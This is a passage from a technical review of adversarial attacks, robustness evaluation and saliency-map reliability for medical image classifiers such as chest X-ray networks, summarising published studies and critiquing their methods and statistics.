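Most convolutional networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the network into the linear pieces described earlier. Two neighboring pieces give the same score where they meet, but each has its own weights, so the gradient jumps at the boundary, and so does the gradient map.

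Suppose a classifier looks at only two pixels, one on each bone of the forearm, and its score is the larger of the two values:

$$s(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)$$

When the two pixels have grey levels of 128 and 127, the score is 128/255, or 0.502, and the gradient map highlights only the first pixel. If the first pixel darkens by one level and the second brightens by one, the score is still 0.502, but the map highlights only the second. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also switches from the first pixel to the second, because the brighter pixel stays brighter along the whole path from the baseline to the image.

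*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) found the same behaviour in real networks. On 512 photographs from ImageNet, perturbations of up to 8 grey levels moved the map's highest scores to irrelevant parts of the picture without changing the predicted label. Even random changes of that size replaced more than 70% of the thousand highest-scoring pixels on average, although the map kept its overall shape. Integrated Gradients was harder to attack than gradient maps or DeepLIFT.

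They explain this with second derivatives. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. Their simplest illustration is a weighted sum passed through a single curve, $s=g(\sum_i w_ix_i)$. Heat cannot move between pixels in this example, because the gradient is always the same list of weights multiplied by one number. A perturbation brightens or dims the whole map, and rescaling the map for display cancels the change. For heat to move, the network needs several units that respond separately, as in the two-pixel example. In such networks, the perturbation that changes the map fastest can be nearly at right angles to the one that changes the score fastest, so a network can resist attacks on its answers and still have a fragile map.

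Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose what the altered saliency map shows. In one case, the highlighted areas spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

Their account is geometric. All the images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged, while the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

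$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(x,x')$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its sharpest curvature. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

This suggests a remedy that needs no retraining. When computing the map, one replaces each ReLU with a rounded version:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(u)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta u}\big)$$

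A smaller β rounds the kink more and lowers the limit on how much the map can change. In the two-pixel example with β = 1,000, the same perturbation still reduces the first pixel's share of the heat from 98% to 2%. With β = 1, about the value Dombrowski and colleagues recommend, the share falls only from 50.1% to 49.9%. SmoothGrad's averaging has a similar effect.

However, the steadier map describes a rounded network, while the diagnosis still comes from the original one. In the example, the rounded map weights both pixels equally. This fairly describes how the classifier behaves on similar images, but only the jumping map shows a clinician which pixel determined this score. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same distinction when they point out that the gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity both before and after the perturbation, which means the fragility lies in the network.

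### A reversed diagnosis under the same map

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest medical test of saliency maps in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They trained two standard networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152, to recognise five findings on chest X-rays from CheXpert, and examined seven saliency methods on 202 test images. They required a map to change when the diagnosis changes substantially and to remain unchanged when the diagnosis stays the same.

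To test the first requirement, the team searched for tiny perturbations that reversed the diagnosis but left the map unchanged. In one patient, the predicted probability of collapsed lung tissue fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the highlighted areas changed little. To test the second, they searched for perturbations that kept the diagnosis but moved the highlighting into a square in the top right corner of the image. The table gives the range over both networks and all seven methods. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images by brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 if they are identical.

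| Test | AUC before | AUC after | Similarity of new map to original (SSIM) | Prediction-saliency correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the diagnosis, keep the map | 0.88 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.02–0.26 |
| Keep the diagnosis, move the map | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32–0.54 | 0.01–0.13 |

An AUC of 0.01 means the network rated almost every healthy patient as more likely to be sick than almost every sick patient. A radiologist comparing the saliency maps would have seen little sign of this.

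Prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) is the team's own measure. For each image $i$, they compute how far the prediction $p_i$ moved and how far the map $m_i$ moved, and then correlate the two over all images:

$$\text{PSC}=\operatorname{corr}_i\Big(D(p_i,p_i'),\;D(m_i,m_i')\Big)$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence in the TRADES loss. It compares each of two distributions with their average. A PSC of 1 would mean larger changes in the diagnosis always came with proportionally larger changes in the map. Zhang and colleagues count values above 0.5 as high. Their abstract gives maxima of 0.25 for the first test and 0.12 for the second, slightly below the highest values in their tables.

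These low correlations mainly confirm that the attacks worked, because the team chose the perturbations to break the link between predictions and maps. In the second test, the predictions barely changed on any image, so there was almost no variation in them for the map changes to correlate with. PSC here doesn't measure how well maps follow diagnoses on ordinary images.

A gradient map can also fail the first requirement while correctly describing the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient map is the same for every image, so an attack can reverse the diagnosis without changing the map. But a clinician who takes the highlighted regions as evidence for the diagnosis would be badly misled, because the same regions would be highlighted for the opposite diagnosis.

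The team also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its weights. They computed perturbations on their own three networks and gave the altered X-rays to the prototype, which produced its own maps. Its average AUC fell by 8.6% over four findings, while the maps' SSIM stayed above 0.88. This shows that the perturbations transfer to a product trained elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the maps, because even a faithful map might change only modestly when the outputs change modestly.

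Two physicians on the study team then tried to pick the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs. The less experienced reader got 63 right and the more experienced one 121. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the changes are hard to see, and suggest that experience helps. But a reader who guessed would get about 135 right, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the score of 121 is compatible with guessing. The score of 63 is too low to be explained by guessing. Unless readers could abstain, an option the article does not mention, the less experienced reader could apparently tell many of the pairs apart but consistently chose the wrong image. The perturbations may therefore have been more visible than the team concluded.

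The team didn't train a robust model for comparison, so the results show how badly saliency maps from standard models can fail under attack, but not whether adversarial training would have prevented those failures.

### Audits without an attacker

Maps from standard models also do poorly on unaltered images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) is the preprint of the work whose four criteria Venkatesh and colleagues later applied to bone X-rays. It tested eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air around the lung) and the other with boxes around pneumonia. Its unusually demanding baseline for localisation was an average of all the expert markings from the training and validation images, used as the "map" for every test patient. The table gives the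 area under the precision–recall curve.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average expert marking, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Seven of the eight methods located disease no better than a picture of where it usually occurs, made without looking at the patient. XRAI did better, but it failed another criterion on both collections. After the team replaced all the network's learned weights with random ones, the XRAI map still resembled the original at least as much as the maps of two random patients usually resemble each other. XRAI scores whole regions of the image, so part of its map probably follows outlines in the X-ray regardless of what the network has learned. XRAI still located disease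 better with trained weights than with random ones, so the weights did matter somewhat.

No method met all four criteria. On repeatability, maps from two networks of the same architecture, trained separately to detect pneumothorax, had an SSIM of 0.643 with XRAI and only 0.176 with SmoothGrad. Two networks trained to outline the disease reached 0.976. Low repeatability isn't always a fault in the map, since two classifiers may use different evidence and faithful maps should then differ. It is still a practical problem for radiologists if the highlighted area moves after their hospital installs an update.

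If the goal is to locate disease, Arun and colleagues advise training a network specifically for that. This is sensible if experts have already marked enough images. But a separate network can't be used to explain why the classifier gave its answer, since the two may depend on different features.

Another audit compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines. Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarises it. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on CheXpert test images. Three others then outlined the same findings so that the team could compare the maps with normal disagreement between experts.

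Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines (IoU) was 24.0% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. It did 29.4% worse than they did on a more lenient test, which required only that the hottest point fall inside the outline. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2% worse. For atelectasis and consolidation, Grad-CAM overlapped better than the radiologists did, though it had no significant advantage on the hottest-point test. A large, smooth highlighted area may be an advantage for findings with vague borders.

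An accurate classifier didn't guarantee a good map. The network recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. Maps were worst for small, elongated and irregular findings. The team left out fractures because the test set had too few, but a hairline fracture is small and elongated, so its maps would probably have been poor. Maps also tended to overlap less with the findings when the network was less confident, which is when a clinician has most reason to consult them.

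The team acknowledges that a poor score doesn't show whether the classifier or the map was at fault.

Results also vary greatly between applications. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of 3D scans without knowing which model had made them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core.

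### What robust training repairs

Training a network to keep its output stable does not necessarily make its saliency map stable. A perturbation within ε can change the two-pixel classifier's score by at most ε, yet its map can jump completely. A classifier that averages the two pixels has the same bound on its score, but its map never changes. Adversarial training penalizes the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is 1 for both classifiers, so to first order it does not favor the one with the stable map. A penalty on the gradient's Euclidean length would favor it, because that length is 0.71 for the average and 1 for the maximum.

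In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi measured how adversarial training affects saliency maps. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To test input-side stability, they added random noise that didn't change the label and compared the maps before and after using SSIM. Adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets. It also made them sparser, as the theory of the ℓ1 penalty predicts. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which, like Hoyer sparsity, rises from 0 to 1 as a map gets sparser.

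On the output side the maps seemed to get worse. The measure here, relative output stability, divides the change in the map φ by the change in the class scores $z$, and takes the worst case over nearby images $x'$ with the same label:

$$\text{ROS}=\max_{x'}\ \frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\|z(x)-z(x')\|}$$

A floor on the denominator prevents division by zero. A higher ROS means a less stable map, despite the name, so it appears in the table as "output instability". All the figures are for gradient maps.

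| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing: clean accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clothing: Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Clothing: output instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: clean accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
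| ImageNette: Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The team concludes that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser but lowers their output-side stability. Part of that drop may come from the formula, which divides the change in the map by the change in the model's scores. Robust training is meant to make the scores change less, and a smaller denominator raises the ratio. Suppose a standard model's map changes by 40% while its scores change by 2, giving a ratio of 0.2. If a robust model's map changes by 10% and its scores by 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. The robust model counts as less stable even though both its map and its scores change less.

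The numerator has a similar problem because it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original heat. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has changed by 100%, though nobody could see the difference. Sparse maps have many such pixels, so sparser maps tend to score worse. A clinician would care more about whether the visible hot spots move, and the noise test is more relevant to that.

The proposed remedy adds a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. If $A$ is the stack of feature maps, the block computes

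$$A_{\text{new}}=A+W\,G(A)$$

where $G$ blurs each feature map slightly and $W$ is a learned mixture of the blurred maps. The aim is to damp rapid fluctuations from one position to the next, which would otherwise carry through to the gradient. The original $A$ also passes through unblurred, so the network can keep fine detail. The team trains the whole network adversarially with the block in place. This differs from the softplus remedy because the smoothing belongs to the classifier, so the map describes the same network that gives the answer.

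Smoothing cancelled about two thirds of the rise in output instability on clothing images and four fifths on ImageNette, but only a twentieth on CIFAR-10. Replacing the Gaussian blur with a simple average left output instability on CIFAR-10 at 2.59, slightly worse than with adversarial training alone. The article doesn't report how much these figures vary between training runs, so the differences on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance. Input-side stability improved most clearly on ImageNette, where clean accuracy fell by another four points.

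Faithfulness matters more to a clinician than either kind of stability. The team used the usual test of removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in performance, and filled the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. With Integrated Gradients, the drop rose from 0.42 for the standard model to 0.49 for the adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10, and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. It hardly changed on clothing images. Robust training seems to make maps somewhat more faithful on photographs, which agrees with the pixel-ranking tests of Shah and colleagues.

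None of this evidence involves medical images, and the settings are far from those a hospital would use. The attack budget for clothing images and CIFAR-10 was ε = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, which is enough to erase a fracture line 50 levels darker than the bone around it. ImageNette had a more realistic budget of 1/255, but the adversarially trained network classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so it is a doubtful example of a robust model. The article's mathematical analysis also covers only a model that passes a single weighted sum through a curve. As in the example of Ghorbani and colleagues, the gradient map of such a model can brighten or dim but can't shift to different parts of the image.

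### Training the map to match the experts

If clinicians want the heat on the diseased region, a more direct approach is to reward the network for putting it there. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, did this with chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around seven kinds of finding. For each diseased image, the training program computes a Grad-CAM map, keeps the hottest half of its positions, and adds a penalty for the share outside the boxes:

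$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\alpha\left(1-\frac{\text{hot positions inside the boxes}}{\text{all hot positions}}\right)$$

The experiments covered 224 networks, trained with different values of the weight α and different scores for computing the Grad-CAM map. For fluid around the lung, the guided network's peak accuracy was about 1 percentage point below the standard network's. Across all seven findings, the median accuracy stayed roughly level as α rose, while the average fell slightly and the results became more variable. In a published example, the highlighted region shrinks from most of the chest to the marked area.

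As α rose from 0.25 to 1, the share of total heat inside the boxes increased, but the share of the hottest half inside the boxes fell. The penalty directly rewards the second share, so giving the penalty more weight should have raised it. The printed formula may explain why it didn't. It counts each position as either hot or not, and small changes in the network's weights don't affect that count, so gradient descent would have nothing to follow. The program presumably used something smoother, but the article doesn't describe it.

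Faruqui and Dubey call the overlap with the experts' boxes spatial faithfulness, but they are measuring clinical alignment. The difference matters more here than with ordinary training, where a match is at least some evidence that the classifier found the disease. When training rewards a match, the network can produce one without changing what it relies on. Each position in the last layer draws on a wide area of the X-ray, so heat over the fracture could still depend partly on a metal marker some distance away.

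Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether training of this kind stops a network from relying on the wrong cue. They built a pneumonia dataset in which 90% of the patients with pneumonia in the training images had been X-rayed from the same direction (front to back or back to front), and they reversed this relation in the test images. A network that relied on the direction of the beam would therefore do worse than chance in testing.

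They compared several ways of using the radiologists' boxes. GradMask penalises the gradient outside the box. ActDiff scrambles the pixels outside the box in a copy of the image, and penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the copy and the original. The table gives the AUC on the test images and the overlap (IoU) between the boxes and two kinds of map.

| Training | AUC | Overlap, gradient map | Overlap, Integrated Gradients |
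|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

GradMask's maps matched the boxes best, but its classifier did no better than chance, so a hospital that chose among these networks by their maps would have picked the wrong one. ActDiff was the best classifier, even though its maps matched the boxes less well than those of the standard network, which had learned to rely on a spurious cue.

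In a second experiment, however, both methods improved the overlap and slightly raised the AUC. The task there was to recognise an enlarged heart, and the misleading cue was the hospital that had taken the X-ray. Viviano and colleagues also acknowledge that their datasets were small and their shifts extreme, and that a misleading cue can lie inside the box, where these penalties don't act. This may have happened in the pneumonia experiment, because beam direction affects the whole chest. A saliency map can therefore highlight the right place while the network responds to the wrong property of the tissue there.

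### Can a convincing map do more harm than a noisy one?

A clinician will probably ignore a speckled saliency map, but may accept a wrong diagnosis because the map highlights a compact, plausible region. If robust training makes maps look better without making the classifier more accurate, it could increase misplaced trust.

The human study in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* offers some support. Sixty-five graduate students with computer vision experience viewed gradient maps for 20 pictures from the clothing and CIFAR-10 datasets, without knowing which of the three models had produced each map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification.

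| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the smoothed model's maps the easiest to understand, and only 15% chose the standard model's. The standard model made about half as many errors on unaltered images as the two robust models on both datasets, but the students trusted it least because its maps looked worst. The team nevertheless presents the higher trust in the robust models as a success. The students weren't clinicians and faced no consequences for mistakes, and the study didn't test whether they could tell correct classifications from incorrect ones.

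Studies of medical decisions give a more mixed picture. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, notes that clinicians generally say they like and understand heat maps, but the maps have much less effect on their diagnoses. In one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the classifier's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a SmoothGrad map, so nearly all the benefit came from the answer. When the explanations led the neurosurgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

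That last figure shows that maps can mislead specialists, but they prompted about twice as many good changes as bad ones. It therefore doesn't support the claim that maps do more harm than good on average. It also doesn't show whether a noisier map would have done less harm, because the comparison was only between a map and no map.

A different kind of explanation, modelled on a dermatologist's reasoning, had a clearer benefit in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with a classifier's answer alone and 82.7% with the explanations added. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

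*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a much larger effect. With Grad-CAM, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they read the same 912 images twice, first without Grad-CAM and then with it, so familiarity with the images could account for much of both gains.

A saliency map can improve a radiologist's accuracy without faithfully showing what the classifier relied on. Suppose a radiologist and a classifier disagree about 20 patients, and the classifier is right about 14 of them. If seeing the map leads the radiologist to defer every time, 14 diagnoses become right and 6 become wrong. Average accuracy rises, even though the map hasn't helped the radiologist tell which of the classifier's answers to believe. A faithful map could raise accuracy further by exposing some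 of the 6 errors, for example by highlighting a metal marker instead of the anatomy. Training that makes every map look right would remove that warning.

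## How should robustness and interpretability be tested together?

Few of the studies above thoroughly tested both robustness and interpretability on the same network. Han and colleagues had radiologists rate saliency maps, but did not report the robust accuracy of the branch that produced them. Najafi and colleagues measured both robustness and coverage, but used a single ten-step attack at one ε. Robustness is easier to measure incorrectly than interpretability. Teams usually notice a programming mistake because it lowers clean accuracy, but a mistake in the attack raises the measured robust accuracy, and few people check for errors when they get the result they hoped for.

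### How a weak attack flatters a classifier

The simplest mistake is to stop the attack too early. Suppose ε is 8/255 and PGD takes ten steps of 0.5/255. No pixel can move more than 5/255 from its starting value, so the attack can't reach the 8/255 limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack fools more images. On everyday photographs at this ε, attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some have needed a million.

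Hidden gradients are harder to spot. Multiplying every score the network gives by 100 changes no diagnosis, because every score keeps its sign. But the borderline wrist's score rises from 0.40 to 40, and the computer rounds its probability of fracture to exactly 1. The factor $p-y$ in the gradient of the loss is then exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to move in, and the team counts the wrist as robust. Yet the perturbation that lowered the score from 0.40 to −0.39 now lowers it from 40 to −39, so it still changes the diagnosis.

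Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published network for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the PGD attack hardly worked. Dividing the network's scores by a constant alone made the measurement of robustness much more accurate.

Some defences hide the gradient on purpose. One keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the score changes abruptly and the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the score of even very similar images. Harmful perturbations still exist, and an attacker can look for them by computing perturbations on a similar undefended network or by querying the defended one many times.

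Carlini and colleagues list checks that expose many faulty attacks:

- Many small steps should do at least as much damage as a single large one.
- A larger ε should never leave more images correctly classified.
- At ε = 0.5, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.
- An attack that uses the network's own weights should beat perturbations computed on another network, and should beat random noise easily.

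Gabriel and Yusuf's attack fails the second check because accuracy rose when they doubled ε. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack can pass every check and still be too weak.

The remaining mistake is to test a defence with a standard attack that wasn't designed for it. Suppose a hospital rounds every X-ray to 16 grey levels before classifying it. Very small changes to the X-ray usually leave the rounded image the same, so the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere and PGD, which relies on gradients, stalls. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, then check the result on the full system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attack adaptive if it is built after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of how the defence works. It also recommends counting an image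 as correct only if no attack fools the classifier on it. If two attacks each fool the classifier on 60 of 100 images, and 40 of those images are the same, together they fool it on 80. Robust accuracy is then 20%, although either attack alone would give 40%.

Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods, and that later attacks broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference and thirteen more published between 2018 and 2020. Nearly all of those thirteen had already withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, who broke the thirteen in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), found that designers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence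 without changing it to suit the new one. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Adversarial training has remained effective, though it reduces accuracy, as described above. Randomized smoothing provably resists perturbations up to a certain size, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that this size is typically smaller than that of perturbations people can't see.

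### What AutoAttack covers

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers would no longer have to tune an attack by hand. It combines four attacks:

1. A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, and when progress stalls it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far. It takes 100 steps.
2. The same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
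3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong class, again for nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which needs no gradient. It changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The second attack deals with the scaling problem. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, the basic form of its loss is

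$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

For a correctly classified image with scores of 6, 4 and 1, the new loss is −2/5, or −0.4. It stays at −0.4 if all the scores are multiplied by 100, so scaling up the scores cannot make the attack's gradient vanish. In tests on networks with per-pixel robust training, changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than using an automatic step size did. Under a well-tuned PGD attack with a fixed step size, average robust accuracy was 54.8% with the usual loss and 50.5% with the new one. With the automatic step size, it was 54.0% and 48.5%.

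Under AutoAttack, all but two of more than 50 networks had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was over 10 percentage points. Even so, Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

The special loss doesn't fit a fracture classifier without changes, because its formula needs a third-highest score, and a fourth in the version aimed at particular classes, but a fracture classifier has only two classes. A two-class classifier hardly needs this loss, though. The gradient of the ordinary loss is the gradient of the score multiplied by $p-y$, and PGD uses only the signs. An attack on the score itself therefore takes the same steps, and it keeps working after $p$ has rounded to 1.

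AutoAttack also can't adapt to a defence. *RobustBench* (2020) describes the public ranking from which Najafi and colleagues took their networks. The ranking generally admits only networks whose gradients are not zero. According to the paper, no known standard test works reliably for defences that break the ranking's rules, so each one needs its own attack. AutoAttack tests only the classifier's answer, so a network can do well on it and still have a fragile saliency map.

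### Sixteen studies of chest X-rays

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Every paper used only one dataset, and nine tested a single architecture. Only two tested a strong defence, while five others used weak or broken ones. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but ran them for very few steps. Nine reduced the task to two classes, although one chest X-ray can show several diseases at once.

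For images with several findings, Ghamizi and colleagues propose k-robust accuracy. Let $T_k(y)$ be the top $k$ true findings and $T_k(\hat y)$ the $k$ findings with the highest scores after the attack. Then

$$\text{acc}_k=\frac{|T_k(y)\cap T_k(\hat y)|}{k}$$

Suppose a patient has fluid around the lung, fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. After the attack, the network's top three findings are fluid around the lung, fluid in the lungs and pneumonia. Two of the three true findings are still in the top three, so the score is 2/3. A measure that required all three to be correct would give 0, the same as if the attack had replaced all of them.

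The article's definition gives no rule for choosing the second and third true findings when an X-ray shows only one disease. In the data, a finding is usually either present or absent, so the formula must fill those places with absent diseases. Even a perfect classifier could score 1/3 on such an image.

The team tested seven networks on three datasets, with 18 possible findings. The table gives results for six networks of the same architecture on X-rays from the ChestX-ray14 collection. The first attack, PGD at ε = 1/255 with 25 steps, pushed each network away from the correct answer in any direction. The second pushed it towards diseases that rarely occur with the one it had found, because such confusions are more dangerous. A random list of $k$ of the 18 findings would score 5.6% for $k=1$ and 16.7% for $k=3$.

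| Training data | Any wrong answer, k = 1 | Any wrong answer, k = 3 | Rare combination, k = 1 | Rare combination, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.8% | 21.4% | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% | 0.2% | 16.5% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 27.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Three collections combined | 4.8% | 32.1% | 3.0% | 11.1% |

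The ranking of the networks by robustness depends on $k$, the test images and the architecture. For example, under the first attack, the network trained on ChestX-ray14 is the most robust for $k=1$, but the one trained on PadChest is the most robust for $k=3$. Ghamizi and colleagues rightly conclude that one dataset and one network are not enough to judge how robust chest X-ray classifiers are.

They also conclude that earlier reports of attacks succeeding 100% of the time are far from true, but their own results undermine this. The attack towards rare combinations brought most networks close to zero for $k=1$, so the first attack had missed many effective perturbations. The network trained on the combined collections fails another of the checks above. Perturbations computed on its own weights left it with 4.8%, but those computed on the other networks left only 2.3% to 2.5%. The tables also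 omit k-accuracy for unaltered images, so readers can't tell how much the attack lowered each score.

Another result looks wrong. When the team raised ε from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the score for $k=3$ fell from 34.6% to 13%, but the score for $k=1$ rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. They suspect that 25 steps were too few for the larger budget. The loss may also be at fault. If it is summed over all 18 findings, the attack can raise it by producing many false findings while leaving the top one in place. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in many evaluations, where even maximizing the loss would not guarantee a wrong answer.

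### Practice in 2026

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, compared four small networks on seven MedMNIST datasets, with five training runs each. They attacked the networks at four values of ε and separately tested noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and missing patches. The network that ranked first on damaged images kept 92% of its clean performance on them but only 18% under PGD, where a different network ranked first. Robustness to one therefore can't be inferred from robustness to the other.

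Ordinary damage also differs between types of image. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 28 kinds of damage specific to medical imaging, including scattered radiation and wrong exposure in X-rays. In tests on networks that outline organs and lesions, nine of the 15 most harmful kinds were specific to medical imaging, so a test borrowed from photography would have left them out.

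Larger experiments can still go wrong at the first step. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested how well perturbations computed on one network fool another, in 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and ε. Raising ε from 2/255 to 32/255 hardly changed the success rate, which stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks attacked through a substitute. They conclude that success depends little on perturbation size, and that researchers should also report how visible the perturbations are.

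The advice is sound, but the data can't support the conclusion. All the networks were trained only on ImageNet, not on medical images, so they will get most tissue slides wrong even without an attack. The team still counted every error after the attack as a success for the attack. The article gives no clean accuracy, so the flat success rate near 80% may largely reflect the networks' ordinary error rate.

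### When the radiologist changes their mind too

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes an attack that sets no limit on the change to each pixel. The attack adds noise to a compressed version of the X-ray, and an image generator then reconstructs the picture, guided by a short text prompt in which one word is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the classifier mislabels the reconstructed X-ray.

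*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* reports that its attack did more damage than PGD on every network. The attack lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.389 for a network that detected collapsed lung tissue, and from 0.832 to 0.488 for one that recognised many diseases. But the PGD used for comparison was suspiciously weak. On a ResNet, it lowered the AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, while the single step of FGSM lowered it to 0.733. A properly tuned PGD might have done more damage than the paper's attack.

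The study's most useful addition is a clinician's judgment of whether each altered image still called for the same diagnosis. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of images in the two-class task, but for only 73.8% in the task with many diseases. An image is adversarial only if the classifier's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. If the generator has added or removed signs of a disease, the classifier may be right to change its answer. The study therefore can't treat the original label as correct for about a quarter of the images in the second task, and its AUC of 0.488 probably overstates how much the altered images reduce the classifier's performance.

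Some of those readings may have changed for other reasons. Radiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier reading of the same X-ray, especially when they can choose among many findings. The team apparently used only one clinician and reports no second reading of unaltered images, which would have shown how often this happens. Pixel attacks need the same check, because a change of 4/255 can erase a faint fracture line.

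### A detector and its untested claim

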